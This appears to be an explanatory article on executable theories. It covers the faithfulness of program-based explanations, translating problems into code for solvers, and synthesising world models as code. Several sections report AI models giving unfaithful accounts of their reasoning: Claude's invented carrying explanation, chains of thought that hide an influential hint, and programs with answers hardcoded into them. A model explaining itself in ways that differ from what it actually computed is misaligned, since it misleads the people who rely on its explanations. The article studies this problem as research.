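# Executable theories: hypotheses written as programs whose execution makes the predictions

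## What an executable theory is and what its faithfulness guarantees

An executable theory is a hypothesis written as a computer program. Running the program on a description of a situation gives the hypothesis's prediction for that situation. Scientists have long worked this way with simulations of orbits, epidemics and markets. Language models have made the practice more common because they write code well. An AI system can now propose a hypothesis as a program, run it, and return the prediction together with the code that produced it.

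Much of the interest in executable theories comes from the problem of explanation. People who rely on an AI system's prediction often want to know why the system made it. Most systems can give some explanation, but it is harder to find out whether that explanation describes the computation that took place. With an executable theory the two cannot differ, because the system makes its prediction by running the same text that it shows. This property is usually called "faithful by construction". The guarantee is real but narrower than it sounds, and its scope depends on what "faithful" means.

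### Faithfulness and what people confuse with it

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose one component makes a decision and a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations, supplies the reasons. The reasons will sound human, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the decision was made. They worry most about cases like a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge.

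Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using correct answers to score faithfulness, because we need faithful explanations of wrong predictions as much as of right ones. If a program calculates the wrong bill because it applies the wrong tax rate, its code is still a faithful explanation of that bill.

Faithfulness is separate from translation accuracy, which is whether a program expresses the same thing as the original problem or hypothesis in ordinary language. If the problem has "at least seven" and the code has "more than seven", the program runs without error and its answer follows from its code, but it has solved a different problem. Some papers use "faithful" in other senses. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026), a paper on turning logic questions into code, uses "semantic unfaithfulness" for programs that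 run but encode the problem wrongly, and researchers on text generation call a summary faithful when it matches its source document. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) note that a summary can be compared with its source, whereas the reasoning that an explanation should match is usually hidden inside the model.

### Why a chain of thought carries no guarantee

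The explanation most users of language models see is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. The answer need not follow from that text, because the same network writes both and, while writing the answer, still has access to the question and to whatever it has computed internally. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which concerns models that turn camera images into movements, states that the action must be produced through the reasoning trace, not alongside it.

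Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) shows that an explanation can describe a valid method without being faithful. The researchers traced how the model Claude adds 36 and 59 internally. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which it had not used.

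In larger tests, researchers put a hint in the prompt and count how often the chain of thought mentions it when the hint changed the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain that omits the hint may only be incomplete, noting that in some models more than half of the chains that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

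Some chains of thought are probably faithful. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small probes to read a model's final answer from its internal activity. On questions that mostly need recall, the probes could do this long before the text revealed the answer. On hard graduate-level science questions, the text and the internal state matched more closely, especially in DeepSeek-R1. But it is hard to tell whether a given chain of thought is faithful. *SIFT* (2026) defines faithfulness as a yes-or-no fact, whether the computation described in the text causally produced the answer, and adds that nobody can observe this directly.

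So researchers use indirect tests, and the tests disagree. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders when the explanations highlight the important parts of an input. One test checks that the model's score stays about the same when only the highlighted words are kept, and another checks that the score falls when those words are deleted. If a film review has two words of praise, either of which is enough for a positive verdict, highlighting only one of them passes the first test and fails the second. Many researchers still rely on chains of thought. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use them, and in 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a central claim or a safety argument depended on the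 chain being faithful.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Write *h* for the hypothesis, that is, the text of the program; *I* for the interpreter, the mechanism that applies a written hypothesis to an input; and *x* for the input. An executable theory's prediction *y* is then

*y* = *I*(*h*)(*x*).

The interpreter *I* turns the text *h* into a function that maps the input *x* to the output *y*. If the program makes random choices, the random seed *r* is also an input, and *y* = *I*(*h*)(*x*, *r*). Faithfulness guarantees only that nothing else affects *y*. If a language model wrote *h* after reading a prompt and some data, then with *x* and *r* fixed, the prompt and the data can change *y* only by changing *h*. A misleading hint in the prompt may still do harm by leading the model to write a different program, but a reader can find the difference in the program's text.

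The first condition for the formula to hold is that the system shows the whole program, including any library, table or constant the program loads from elsewhere. Comments do not count as part of the program. Lyu and colleagues have their language model mix plain-language comments with code, but only the code produces the answer, so a comment can be wrong without affecting the result.

The interpreter must also be fixed and known. Python meets this condition because its rules are public and stay the same from one hypothesis to the next. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a trained network to execute the programs, so its predictions depend partly on the network's weights. Finally, nothing may override the program's output. Some systems let the language model guess when the program crashes, or change a result that looks odd. The guarantee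 doesn't cover those answers, and users can't identify them unless the system records how it produced each answer.

These are facts about how engineers have wired a system together, so they are much easier to check than facts about a network's hidden reasoning, but someone still has to check them. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Their example is attention, a component of neural networks that many researchers took for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it. They also argue that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, because an explanation approximates the model and loses information, so the two must diverge on some inputs. This argument applies fully to a program that only summarizes a network, but not to an executable theory, because the theory is itself the model that makes the prediction.

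Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought: each step should matter to the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the steps, the steps should include every important cause, and the reasoning should be sound. An executable theory automatically meets the second and third. It can fail the first, since programs often contain lines that never run or that compute values nothing uses, though deleting a line and running the program again will reveal this. Execution also doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, but Barez and colleagues themselves allow that a model can reason incorrectly and still have a faithful explanation.

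### A bell, twice

Here is a complete executable theory about a bell:

```
def bell_rings(day):
    period = 7
    return day % period == 0
```

The sign `%` gives the remainder after division, so the hypothesis is that the bell rings when `day % 7 == 0`, which is every seventh day. The program predicts a ring on day 14, when the remainder is 0, and none on day 15, when it is 1. Changing the 7 in this stated reason to a 5 makes the remainder 4 on day 14 and 0 on day 15, so both predictions reverse, exactly as the new reason requires.

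A second system prints the same three lines, but it gives the day to a neural network trained on old records of the bell and reports the network's answer, which is a ring on day 14 and none on day 15. A user who only looks at the screen sees no difference. If the user changes the 7 to a 5, this system still predicts a ring on day 14, because the network makes the prediction and the program is only displayed. The network might even forecast better than the program. It could have learned from the records that the bell stays silent on holidays, and then its prediction for a holiday would be right but the displayed reason would be wrong.

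Some serious proposals have a similar structure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would generate explicit causal explanations but answer questions through a trained inference network. The paper concedes that some answers would be approximately correct but hard to interpret fully.

Comparing outputs cannot show which of the two bell systems one has. Researchers call the rate at which an explanation reproduces a model's decisions its fidelity. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, using fidelity as evidence of faithfulness relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They do not defend this assumption, and a list of the numbers 7, 14, 21 and so on up to 98 refutes it. The list and the rule make the same predictions for the first hundred days, but only the rule uses division. *Two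 Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes the same situation with language models. Seven open models either solved a mathematics problem or received the correct answer with an instruction to justify it. The researchers kept only correct solutions, so one cannot distinguish the two kinds of text by their final answers.

Predictive tests do have some value. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how far a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer (another language model) to predict its answers to similar questions. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the score is

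(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Eighteen models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, which is a real gain, although in roughly 5 to 15% of cases the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. An observer who can run an executable theory has *A*₁ = 1, and so a score of 1 whenever there was room to improve. The second bell system would also score 1 on any set of days where network and program agree. A faithful explanation ought to do well on this measure, then, but doing well does not establish faithfulness.

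### Explanations that run after the fact

Some explanations can be executed but are not executable theories. In *TRUE* (Yang, 2026), a framework for explaining language models' reasoning, a model writes its explanation as a list of operations on named variables, without intermediate values or a final answer. A "blind" verifier then tries to carry out the operations without seeing the original problem. The verifier combines a language model (GPT-4o-mini), which interprets the steps, with conventional tools for operations such as arithmetic. Yang calls the explanation trustworthy if the verifier reaches the correct answer.

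Yang took 200 problems from each of six benchmarks and measured the share of the model's correct answers that the verifier could recover. Averaged over four prompting methods, the share was 98.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 38.5% on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, recovery depended heavily on the prompting method. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt and a plan-first prompt gave almost the same accuracy, 71.5% and 70.0%, but the verifier failed to recover 4.2% of the correct answers from the chain-of-thought prompt and 54.3% of those from the plan-first prompt.

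This is useful for judging whether a written solution is complete enough for someone else to follow. Yang also takes a low failure rate as a sign of more faithful reasoning, but the test cannot support that. The verifier's success shows only that the written steps can lead to the same answer, not that the model used them. For example, Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would pass because those steps give 95. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to gold labels also applies. Because the test requires the correct answer, it would count an exact record of how a model reached a wrong answer as untrustworthy. A failure may also have little to do with the model's reasoning, since on HotpotQA, as Yang notes, the steps cannot encode the outside facts that the answer needs.

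If the system discarded the model's own answer and reported the verifier's instead, the steps would be used to produce the output. The guarantee would still be incomplete as long as a language model interpreted the steps.

### What remains open

Only observation can decide whether the bell rings every seventh day. A program with a 5 in place of the 7 is exactly as faithful, though at most one of the two is a good theory of any particular bell. If a prediction fails on day 21, faithfulness guarantees that the fault lies in the displayed program or its input, not in some unstated line of reasoning.

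The formula also doesn't require *h* to be understandable. A Python file could list every weight of a large neural network as a constant, followed by the network's multiplications and additions. Running the file would give the network's predictions, so it would be an executable theory that satisfies every condition above, but it would explain almost nothing to a human reader. The guarantee is useful only for programs that people can read, which restricts the hypotheses one can use.

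The formula also doesn't cover where the program came from. Lyu and colleagues built a system in which a language model translates a question into code that a conventional solver runs, and they say that the translation stage remains opaque. The model may have worked out the answer beforehand and written a program that just prints it. In the bell example, the three lines would be the same whether a language model put 7 in the second line because it measured the gaps in the records or because weekly bells are common in the text it learned from.

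## Translating a problem into code and letting a solver answer it

Many systems that get their answers from code work in two stages. First, a language model, which researchers call a formalizer in this role, translates a question from ordinary language into a program. Then a solver, which is a fixed algorithm such as a theorem prover or a planner, derives the answer from that program. The program usually describes one question rather than a general theory, but the formula *y* = *I*(*h*)(*x*) still applies. The program is *h*, the solver is *I*, and *x* is often empty because the program already contains the names and numbers from the question.

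Researchers who built these pipelines in 2022 and 2023 reported more correct answers than with chain of thought, as well as faithful explanations. The faithfulness comes from how the pipeline is built, whichever language model it uses. The gain in accuracy depended on the models of that time and has since disappeared on several kinds of problem.

### A family story in two stages

Lyu and colleagues named their version Faithful Chain-of-Thought. One of their test sets, CLUTRR, consists of short stories about families. In one story Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, Dorothy's son Vincent turns up later, and the question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. In the translation stage, the language model splits this into two smaller questions, notes which words of the story support each answer, and writes each answer as a formal expression. Leaving out the notes, its output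 is:

```
# How is Vincent related to Dorothy?
relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son
# How is Dorothy related to Gabrielle?
relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = daughter
```

The problem-solving stage uses only the two `relation` lines. Its solver is a small program with a table of rules for combining family relations. One rule is `son@daughter = grandson`, meaning that a daughter's son is a grandson. The solver applies this rule and returns "grandson". In a longer story, it applies rules repeatedly until one relation is left.

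If the model had misread the story and written `brother` in the first expression, the answer would wrongly have been that Vincent is Gabrielle's son, since the brother of one's daughter is one's son. Anyone who compared the two lines with the story could find the mistake. To follow the calculation, they would also need the table of rules, which people wrote in advance and which counts as part of the program.

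Lyu and colleagues used other languages for other tasks. The model writes Python for school mathematics. For a kitchen robot, it writes a goal in PDDL, a language for planning problems, and a planner finds the actions that reach the goal. For some general-knowledge questions, it writes Datalog, a language of facts and rules. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies both densities from memory and the Datalog program only compares them, so the solver would not correct a wrong density.

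### What the 2023 experiments found

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on nine of them. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.3% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, from 48.5% to 58.9% on CLUTRR, and from 59.9% to 81.6% on Date Understanding, where the model has to work out a date from a description. Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.0% on the tenth dataset, StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

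When the researchers sampled 40 answers from the model and took the most common one, the advantage on GSM8K shrank from 9 points to 2, but on CLUTRR it grew from about 10 points to 26. Voting seems to have removed many of the arithmetic errors in chain of thought, but not to have helped it follow long series of family relations. Outside researchers can no longer repeat most of these tests because OpenAI withdrew the model in March 2023.

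Lyu and colleagues tested the solver's contribution by removing it and having Codex write the answer itself after writing the program. Accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on Date Understanding and 19.4 on CLUTRR. This left GSM8K accuracy at about 21.5%, compared with 63.3% when Codex used an ordinary chain of thought. This is probably because a chain of thought writes down each intermediate number, whereas a program mostly contains variable names, so Codex had to do all the arithmetic at once. The 50.8-point drop therefore measures how poorly Codex worked out a program's result without running it. Writing a program and running it with the solver beat chain of thought on GSM8K by a much smaller 9 points.

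Removing the solver raised accuracy by 2.9 points on SayCan, the kitchen-robot dataset. Each step in the model's text already corresponded to one robot action, so little planning remained.

Removing the comments made little difference on three of the four datasets in this part of the study, but it clearly lowered accuracy on CLUTRR, where one introductory comment line alone raised accuracy by 31.3 points. The solver ignores comments, so they can only have helped by changing the code that Codex wrote after them.

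A wrong program can still give the right answer. Lyu and colleagues therefore asked crowd workers to judge the reasoning chains behind correct answers, including both the comments and the code. The workers accepted more than 90% of the chains for the mathematics, sports and robot tasks, 88.0% for CLUTRR, 87.9% for Date Understanding and 66.7% for StrategyQA. The researchers then checked the rejected chains for the last three and found that all of the CLUTRR chains were correct, as were 41.7% of those for Date Understanding and 8.3% of those for StrategyQA. Some workers wrongly thought that the code misused a Python date library, and others objected that there was a better way to solve the problem. On CLUTRR, an ambiguity in the data confused them, since the grandmother of one's child may be one's mother or mother-in-law.

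On StrategyQA, most of the complaints were justified. Its questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can easily be right by accident. When asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, the model correctly answered yes, but its reasoning included the false claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. The guarantee was useful here because anyone could see the error in the reasoning. On the date questions, however, readers sometimes judged correct code to be wrong, so their complaints were not always reliable.

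Nothing in the pipeline explains why Codex wrote `son` in the first expression, because the translation stage, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, stays opaque.

### Who does the search

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides solving a problem into three tasks: parsing the text into a formal description, planning the steps that lead to the answer, and executing those steps. Systems differ in whether they leave the planning to the solver.

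| What the language model writes | Parsing | Planning | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | language model | language model | language model |
| Imperative program | language model | language model | interpreter |
| Declarative program | language model | solver | solver |

An imperative program lists the steps the computer should carry out, in order. In PAL (Program-aided Language Models) and Program of Thoughts, two early systems, a language model writes imperative programs in Python. A declarative program states the conditions the answer must meet, and the solver searches for an answer that meets them.

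Ye and colleagues give an example about three children who have caught 339 Pokémon between them. Alex has caught 5 more than Stan, and Stan has caught 13 fewer than four times as many as Adelwolfe. How many has Stan caught? A declarative program needs only these equations:

```
alex = stan + 5
stan = 4 * adelwolfe - 13
alex + stan + adelwolfe = 339
```

The solver finds that Stan has 147. An ordinary Python interpreter could not run the first line, because `stan` has no value yet. To write an imperative program, the language model would have to do the algebra itself to get something like `stan = (4 * (339 - 5) - 13) / 9`. In the example, the model got the algebra wrong, and its program returned −94. A chain of thought used the same letter for Stan's and Adelwolfe's totals and gave 66.

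Both kinds of program are faithful by construction, but the equations are easier to check against the question because each of the three matches one of its clauses. The 9 in the imperative version appears nowhere in the question, so a reader would have to redo the algebra to confirm it. But the equations don't show how the solver reached 147. For that the reader needs a proof, which Ye and colleagues say all the solvers they considered can produce.

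With Codex, the declarative approach scored 69.4% on a subset of GSM8K that requires systems of equations, against 43.4% for imperative programs. On the full GSM8K, the two scored about the same (71.8% against 72.7%), since most of those problems can be solved one step after another. Ye and colleagues point out that the CLUTRR solver in Faithful Chain-of-Thought only carries out steps that the language model has already planned. On CLUTRR, leaving the planning to the solver raised accuracy from 58.9% to 68.3%.

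*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses four formal languages, each with its own solver, for different kinds of logic problem. If a puzzle puts a blue book to the right of a yellow one on a shelf of five, the program gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and adds the condition `blue_book > yellow_book`. Pan and colleagues reported average improvements across five datasets of 39.2% over direct answers and 18.4% over a chain of thought. LINC, also from 2023, translates both the premises and the proposed conclusion into first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some", and a theorem prover determines whether the conclusion follows.

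They describe the reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct", but that condition concerns the accuracy of the translation, not faithfulness. A more serious problem for the guarantee is that, on some tasks, they used a language model to turn the solver's output into the final answer, a step outside the program.

Declarative solvers also detect more kinds of problems. An interpreter for imperative code can report only that a program is malformed or has crashed, while a constraint solver can also report that the conditions contradict each other, as *x* = *y* + 1 and *y* = *x* + 1 do, or that more than one answer satisfies them. Ye and colleagues use these signals to withhold doubtful answers, and Pan and colleagues send error messages back to the language model so it can repair its program.

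How often a program fails to parse depends a good deal on the language. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, gave GPT-4o school mathematics problems with very large numbers. When it wrote Prolog, a logic programming language, it solved 49% on its first attempt and 71% when it could retry up to ten times after syntax errors. With Python, it solved 75% and 76%. He and Wang suggest this is because models have seen far more Python. Adding one worked example to the prompt raised Prolog's first-attempt score to 73%, so much of the problem was that the model didn't know what form to use.

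### Does the accuracy gain survive?

On GSM8K, chain of thought now works better than code for a strong model. In He and Wang's experiments, GPT-4o solved 94.6% of the problems with a chain of thought, 87.7% by writing Python and 85.8% by writing Prolog. The arithmetic is easy for a model this strong, and translating the problem gives it another chance to lose something the wording implies. The much weaker CodeLlama, with 13 billion parameters, still gained from code, improving from 22.1% to 38.9%.

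GPT-4o does not produce the long reasoning that newer models write before they answer. In *Once Upon an Input*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on Faithful Chain-of-Thought, tested three models on 30 datasets, including one such reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They compared their own method, per-instance program synthesis, with chain of thought and Program of Thoughts. Their method first has the model rate itself on a list of questions, such as how easy the problem would be to formalize, and uses the ratings to choose between code and a chain of thought. If it chooses code, the model extracts the relevant data from the question and writes a program that takes the data as input. A checker looks for faults such as syntax errors and answers written straight into the code, and the model revises the program to fix them.

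For o4-mini, the overall scores were 0.304 with a chain of thought, 0.340 with Program of Thoughts and 0.397 with the new method. These are harmonic means, which give the lowest scores the most weight. The ordinary averages are about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.53. By that measure, asking for code every time did not improve the score, but choosing when to use it raised the score by about five points.

The results on individual tasks show why. On CLUTRR, the family stories, o4-mini scored 76.2% with a chain of thought and 80.0% with Program of Thoughts, but only 1.2% of its programs did any real computation. The rest had the answer written into them, so execution does not explain the small difference. On a task about calculating with times, which resembles Date Understanding, a chain of thought scored 87.5% and Program of Thoughts 90.0%. The three datasets that provided the strongest evidence for translation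 in 2023 thus offer little support for it with later models.

Code still helped o4-mini on tasks with a lot of bookkeeping. Per-instance synthesis raised its score from 27.5% to 59.4% on damaged tables and from 8.1% to 34.4% on tracking objects that people swap. It lowered the score on Boolean expressions from 55.0% to 41.9%, although these seem ideal for a program. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, when only one of the two routes gave the right answer, the method picked that route 65.3% of the time.

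Translation does worst when a conclusion depends on information the text doesn't state. On EntailmentBank, where the model must connect known facts to a conclusion, He and Wang found that GPT-4o scored 81.8% with a chain of thought and 27.4% with Prolog. The code tended to leave out rules that people take for granted because they know what the words mean. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found something similar.

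In that study, a solver given legal texts translated into logic often could not decide either way because the formulas contained too little information. For several language models, accuracy was highest when the model judged the formulas itself, even though its verdicts differed from the solver's and were not guaranteed to follow from the formulas.

### Puzzles with a large search

Zebra puzzles are the opposite case, because they contain everything the solver needs. A puzzle describes a row of houses whose occupants differ in name, pet, job and so on, and a list of clues determines who lives where. With *N* houses and *M* kinds of attribute there are (*N*!)^*M* possible arrangements, which for six houses and six attributes is about 10¹⁷. Translating the clues into code is easy, but finding the one arrangement that fits them all can take a lot of trial and error.

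On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 such puzzles, He and Wang report that GPT-4o scored 28.2% with a chain of thought. It scored 38.1% when they asked for Python, and 71.7% when they also showed it one example of declarative code. On the hard puzzles, CodeLlama, a small model, scored 20.0% with a declarative example and a solver, more than twice GPT-4o's 8.9% without a solver.

*Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) presents a small language for such problems. The language model first defines what a solution looks like, for example a list of houses in which no two occupants share a name. It then writes a function that checks a proposed solution against the clues. For the clue that Bob uses a certain phone, the function finds the house whose occupant is Bob and requires that its occupant use that phone. The system converts both the definition and the function into C, and a program-checking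 tool searches for a solution that passes. If the code is malformed or the clues contradict each other, the system starts over.

This method raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 24.9% to 91.4%. The best direct result at the time was 71.4%, from OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. Llama's advantage came entirely from the hard puzzles, where it scored 88.9% and o1-preview scored 60.8%. On easy puzzles o1-preview was slightly ahead, with 98.6% against 97.9%. Kesseli and colleagues caution that they tested only logic puzzles and that other search problems may be harder to formalize.

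Models that answer directly have since caught up with that result. By June 2026 the top entry on the ZebraLogic leaderboard was o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, with 91.7%. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reached 97.9% with a 24-billion-parameter open model and a different solver. Its encoding turns each clue into a set of options, and the solver must choose exactly one option per clue without putting any attribute in two houses. Because a zebra puzzle has only one solution, the language model has to revise its translation if the solver finds none or several.

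Their own tests of direct answering are less informative because they limited each answer on ZebraLogic to 4,096 tokens (word fragments), which is very short for a reasoning model. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 35.5% when answering directly, half the score of the version without long reasoning. It scored only 39.4% even as a formalizer, but reached 60.3% on a set of much larger puzzles where the limit was 30,720 tokens. The shorter limit therefore probably explains much of its low scores on the smaller puzzles.

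On those larger puzzles, which have up to eight houses and ten attributes, the model gpt-oss-20b solved 84.8% through the exact-cover pipeline and none directly. Every direct attempt ran out of tokens before giving a solution, so the token limit partly explains the zero. Direct solving still has a real disadvantage, because its text grows with the search, whereas the formalizer mostly has to write one statement per clue. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, and the puzzle size at which direct answers begin to fail has surely changed since o3-mini.

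Stronger models also complicate the comparison. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) reports that reasoning models asked only to translate a problem often solve it themselves first. This usually just wastes effort, but it occasionally voids the solver's guarantee.

### Solvers that a model writes once

In *REACOMP*, Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 records of a language model's reasoning on one type of task, including failures. They gave these to a coding agent, a language model that can write, run and correct software. The agent turned the useful strategies into a Python program that solves new tasks of that type without calling a language model.

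In one benchmark, PBEBench, each task gives pairs of words before and after a series of text replacements, and the goal is to find the replacements. On the hard version, with up to 20 replacements in a row, the language model gpt-oss-120b solved 68.4% of tasks when allowed 32 attempts per task, which cost about $58. Seven solvers written by coding agents together solved 84.7%, and writing them cost about $7. On the easier version, the language model solved more than the solvers, 93.8% against 91.3%. In a second benchmark, the goal is to find logical rules that classify trains. On its hardest quarter, a language model with feedback solved 34.4% of tasks. Running a solver first and using the language model only for the remaining tasks raised this to 58.0%.

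The agent needed the reasoning records. Without them, one solver's accuracy on the hard replacement tasks dropped from 74.7% to 24.8%. Chance also affected the results, since three runs on identical records produced solvers whose accuracy ranged from 51.8% to 74.7%. In both benchmarks, a program can check at once whether a proposed answer fits the examples, which is not possible for many real problems.

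Naik and colleagues also tested the solvers on real data from historical linguistics, asking them to predict how words changed between an ancestral language and its descendants. Together the solvers reached 80.1%, but performance fell to about 30% when the rules had to be compact. Naik and colleagues take this as a sign that the solvers tend to write rules that fix individual examples instead of finding general sound changes.

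## Finding a program that explains observations

The solvers in historical linguistics had to work out their rules from data. Computer scientists call this program synthesis from examples, which means automatically searching for a program that reproduces a set of observations. A scientist trying to find a law from measurements faces the same kind of problem.

A reader can check a program found from data only by comparing its predictions with the observations, because there is no original question to check it against, as there is for a translated program. Many different programs may match the observations, so the one chosen can fit all the data and still be false.

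### The search loop

Most current systems use a language model as the proposer. The proposer reads some of the observations and writes one or more candidate programs. The system runs each candidate on the recorded inputs and scores it by comparing its outputs with the recorded ones. If no candidate is good enough, the system sends the failures back to the proposer, either as error messages or as inputs with their expected and actual outputs. The proposer writes a repaired version, which the system tests the same way. The loop stops when a program reproduces all the recorded outputs, when repairs no longer help, or when the budget runs out.

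The simplest score is the share of observations that the program reproduces:

*S*(*h*) = (number of observations *i* for which *I*(*h*)(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of observations, *xᵢ* is an input and *yᵢ* is the output on record for it.

Suppose the record of the bell covers days 1 to 14, with rings on days 7 and 14. A first candidate might be `return day == 7`, which is right on 13 of the 14 days and so scores 0.93. A program that always predicts silence would score 0.86. The system reports that the candidate missed the ring on day 14, and the proposer might then write `return day % 7 == 0`, which scores 1 and ends the search. But `return day in (7, 14)` also scores 1, and it predicts silence on day 21, when the other program predicts a ring.

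The proposer is usually an opaque neural network, but as with a formalizer, this doesn't affect the accepted program's faithfulness, because the proposer takes no part in running it. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the language model in such systems as the author of the world model, and the world model as the code together with its executor. The proposer does determine which theories get tested, so scoring can't find the right theory if the proposer never writes it.

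### Ideas in words first

In *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 first wrote hypotheses in ordinary language and then translated them into Python. The researchers reasoned that ordinary language is good for stating the general idea but too ambiguous to test, while code can be tested but is full of details that distract a language model.

They tried this on 100 tasks from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one coloured grid into another. For each task, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses, condensed them to 8, and wrote 8 programs for each. It then had up to three rounds to repair the programs. If no program reproduced every example, the system used the one that reproduced the most.

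The method solved 30 of the 100 tasks, compared with 17 when GPT-4 predicted the grids directly. Models have improved a lot since then, but the losses at each stage are still informative. GPT-4 generated a correct hypothesis for only 49 tasks. When a person picked out the correct hypothesis, GPT-4 turned 33 of the 49 into working programs. With human-written hypotheses, it solved 45 tasks by coding them as programs, but only 19 by applying them directly.

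Wang and colleagues also noticed that programs that fitted all the examples almost always gave the right answer on the new grid. This is probably because each ARC example is a whole grid, and a wrong rule is unlikely to get several grids exactly right by accident. Each day in the bell record is a single yes or no, so a wrong program is much more likely to fit several days by chance.

### World models written as code

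Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, applied the loop to an agent that acts in an environment. Their agent writes a world model in Python. The program takes the current state *s* and an action *a* and returns the predicted next state:

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

This is the earlier formula with *f* = *I*(*h*) and the pair (*s*, *a*) as the input *x*. Another function returns the reward for an action. Each observation is a transition: a state, an action and the state that followed. The agent collects these transitions by acting.

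A planner uses the program to try out actions without taking them. It gives the program the current state and a possible action, feeds the predicted state back in with another action, and continues for several steps. After trying many such sequences, it picks the one whose final state comes closest to the goal. The agent then carries out the first action or the first few, observes what happens, and plans again.

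Tang and colleagues require the program to fit the observations and to be optimistic about the reward the agent can reach. They define this optimism as a logical constraint between the program and the planner. On grid worlds and planning tasks, their agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that consult a language model as they act. It saves computation because the language model builds the simulation but is not needed to run it, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), which uses a tree search to choose among edits to the code, reports that its programs ran ten thousand to a million times faster than a language model predicting the next state.

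PoE-World (2025) replaces the single program with many small ones. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a product of "programmatic experts" with learned weights. The weights affect the predictions, so a system has to show them along with the code for the guarantee to hold.

### An arm with a floating fingertip

*VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) gives a clear example of a theory that fits its data but is false. A simulated robot arm has two links, each 0.12 metres long, joined at an elbow. The state contains the two joint angles and the fingertip's position, and the task is to bring the fingertip to a target.

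Bai and Xiong ran six earlier methods for writing code world models, including WorldCoder and PoE-World, with three language models each. Of the 18 resulting programs, 17 loaded, and none of these contained a sine or a cosine. They moved the fingertip as if it were a free point on a plane. In simplified form, such a program looks like this:

```
x = x + a * shoulder_turn + b * elbow_turn
y = y + c * shoulder_turn + d * elbow_turn
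```

The real fingertip is at the end of the arm, so its position follows from the shoulder angle *θ*₁, the elbow angle *θ*₂ and the link length *L*:

*x* = *L* cos *θ*₁ + *L* cos(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

*y* = *L* sin *θ*₁ + *L* sin(*θ*₁ + *θ*₂)

The wrong law can fit when movements are small. Suppose the arm points along the *x* axis, with the fingertip at (0.24, 0). If the shoulder turns by 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, the fingertip moves to (0.239, 0.024). A free-point program with *a* = 0 and *c* = 0.24 predicts (0.240, 0.024), which is off by about a millimetre. But if the shoulder turns through a quarter circle, the fingertip ends up at (0, 0.24), while the program predicts (0.24, 0.38), which is 0.45 metres from the shoulder even though the arm is only 0.24 metres long.

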